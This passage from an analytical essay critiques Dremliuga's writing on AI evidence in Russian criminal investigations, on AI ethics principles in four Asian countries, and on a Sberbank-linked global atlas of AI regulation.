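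The strict answer would exclude much of what they recommend, because they say most current systems are not transparent enough. Yet they list eight uses for deep neural networks in investigations, including developing theories of a crime, spotting forged documents, finding hidden files and judging whether there is enough evidence to bring charges. They also cite research on serial crimes in which AI predicted an offender's age, criminal record, mental illness and distance from home "with high accuracy", but they give no figures.

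The comparison with coffee grounds is unfair to opaque systems. The police can test a program on solved cases and count its mistakes, and if it does much better than chance, it provides information even if nobody knows how. But a defendant can't tell from a good average whether the program was wrong about him, and he can't question it as he could a human expert. This is a better argument for the strict answer, and the paper comes close to it in calling explainability perhaps the most important of the seven properties.

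A court could reasonably give different answers for different uses. If an opaque program finds a hidden file on a suspect's laptop, the judge can read the file and doesn't have to trust the program. If the program classifies a signature as forged, that result is itself the evidence, and without an explanation the court should probably exclude it. The paper lists both kinds of use without separating them, and it doesn't discuss the rules on admissible evidence in Russia's Code of Criminal Procedure, which a court would have to apply.

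### AI principles in four Asian countries

In his article with Korobeev, Dremliuga relied on a British checklist and a European charter. In his 2022 article, he argued that Western principles for regulating AI often suit Russia badly, and looked instead to China, Singapore, South Korea and Japan. He chose these countries for their places in the World Economic Forum's digital rankings, and because other scholars had already written a great deal about Europe and North America. He didn't give Russia's departure from the Council of Europe in March of that year as a reason.

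Dremliuga prefers laws for particular technologies to one law for the whole digital economy, and expects this to reduce conflicts between rules. That seems optimistic, because several sets of rules would apply at once to a driverless car, which combines AI, sensors, wireless networks and personal data.

China's 2017 plan sets a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030 and makes civilian advances available for military use. Its 2021 ethical rules cover human well-being, fairness, privacy, human control and accountability. They also require people to learn about AI ethics and to avoid exaggerating or playing down the risks, which Dremliuga says is rare in national codes. He describes the four countries' approach as "soft regulation", but misses China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022. In 2026 China still has no single AI law. CADE's *Overview of AI policy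 in 15 jurisdictions* calls its framework multilayered. The framework includes the 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services, which *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) compares with four other early regulatory efforts.

Singapore's strategy is more practical, with national projects for freight, city services, chronic disease, education and border control. Under its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework, AI should be explainable, transparent, fair and human-centric. Many companies have made the framework binding on their own staff, and in May 2022 the government announced AI Verify, a toolkit for companies to test their systems against such principles. Singapore still has no general AI law in 2026 and relies on voluntary guidance and broader laws, such as the one on personal data.

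South Korea adopted an AI strategy in 2019 and ethical standards in December 2020. Dremliuga says the standards have two core principles but lists three: human dignity, the public good, and using AI for its proper purpose. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2025) found that, among the jurisdictions it monitored, only China, the EU and South Korea had adopted regulatory frameworks for AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026.

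Japan's 2019 AI principles are dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. They warn against depending too heavily on AI or using it to control people's behavior. Japan passed an AI law in 2025, mainly to promote research and use. The law has no penalties for companies. The research service of Ukraine's parliament includes both Japan and South Korea in its 2026 survey of AI legislation.

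Dremliuga finds the four countries' principles very similar. He thinks they put the prosperity of society and the state ahead of the individual, and he recommends this approach for Russia. He calls it a passive humanism, in which developers must make technology humane and the authorities supervise them. He also sees common ground with the West, since codes everywhere protect human dignity and people should be responsible for the damage their systems cause.

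His own summaries don't support the main conclusion very well. The Chinese rules put public interests first, but South Korea's standards begin with human dignity, and Japan's aim is for people of different backgrounds to pursue their own well-being. He even says that most Western rules contain the same principle. He bases the contrast with the West largely on Confucian, Buddhist and animist traditions, citing Jiro Kokuryo, an editor of the book from the Google project. He doesn't examine any Western code in detail.

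The case for Russia is even weaker. Dremliuga never explains what makes Western rules unsuitable there or why rules with Confucian roots would work better. High digital rankings don't show that a country's ethical principles caused its success, especially when most of the documents he studied date from 2019 or later. He also contradicts himself on human-centered AI. When he discusses Singapore, he doubts that the principle needs emphasis, because all social rules exist for people. But in the conclusion he says laws must include it, because technology is anti-human unless somebody forces its developers and operators to consider people.

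### The regulation atlas

Dremliuga also took part in a much broader comparison that year. *System approach to the study of state policies and formation of ethics* (Chache, Dremlyuga and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the book *Global Atlas of Artificial Intelligence Regulation: Oriental Vector*. The atlas covers 31 jurisdictions and 16 international organizations, and compares regulation in six areas: strategic planning, health care, uncrewed vehicles, personal data, public administration and ethics.

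The atlas is presented as the first systematic attempt to develop common criteria for this kind of comparison. Such criteria are useful because counting AI laws can be misleading. One country may have a special law on driverless cars, while another lets companies test them under ordinary traffic rules.

The atlas assesses how regulation affects the development of AI technologies, which is a narrower question than whether the regulation is good. A privacy law could slow developers down and still be worth having, and a country could attract them by leaving patients or passengers with little protection. The atlas's focus may reflect ties to Sberbank, which develops AI and has an obvious interest in how the state regulates it. Chache, N. A. Tretyakova and A. V. Neznamov all had posts at the bank. Dremliuga was the only one of the four without a Sberbank affiliation, although he headed a joint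 master's program with the bank.

Two of Dremliuga's co-authors later returned, without him, to the question of what Russia should do. In *What is “Regulatory Path” for Russia?*, Neznamov, Chache and Churilova describe a Russian model with a "hybrid approach" and see a worldwide preference for flexible rules over uniform ones. The atlas paper, which the journal accepted on November 1, 2022, is Dremliuga's latest known publication on AI.
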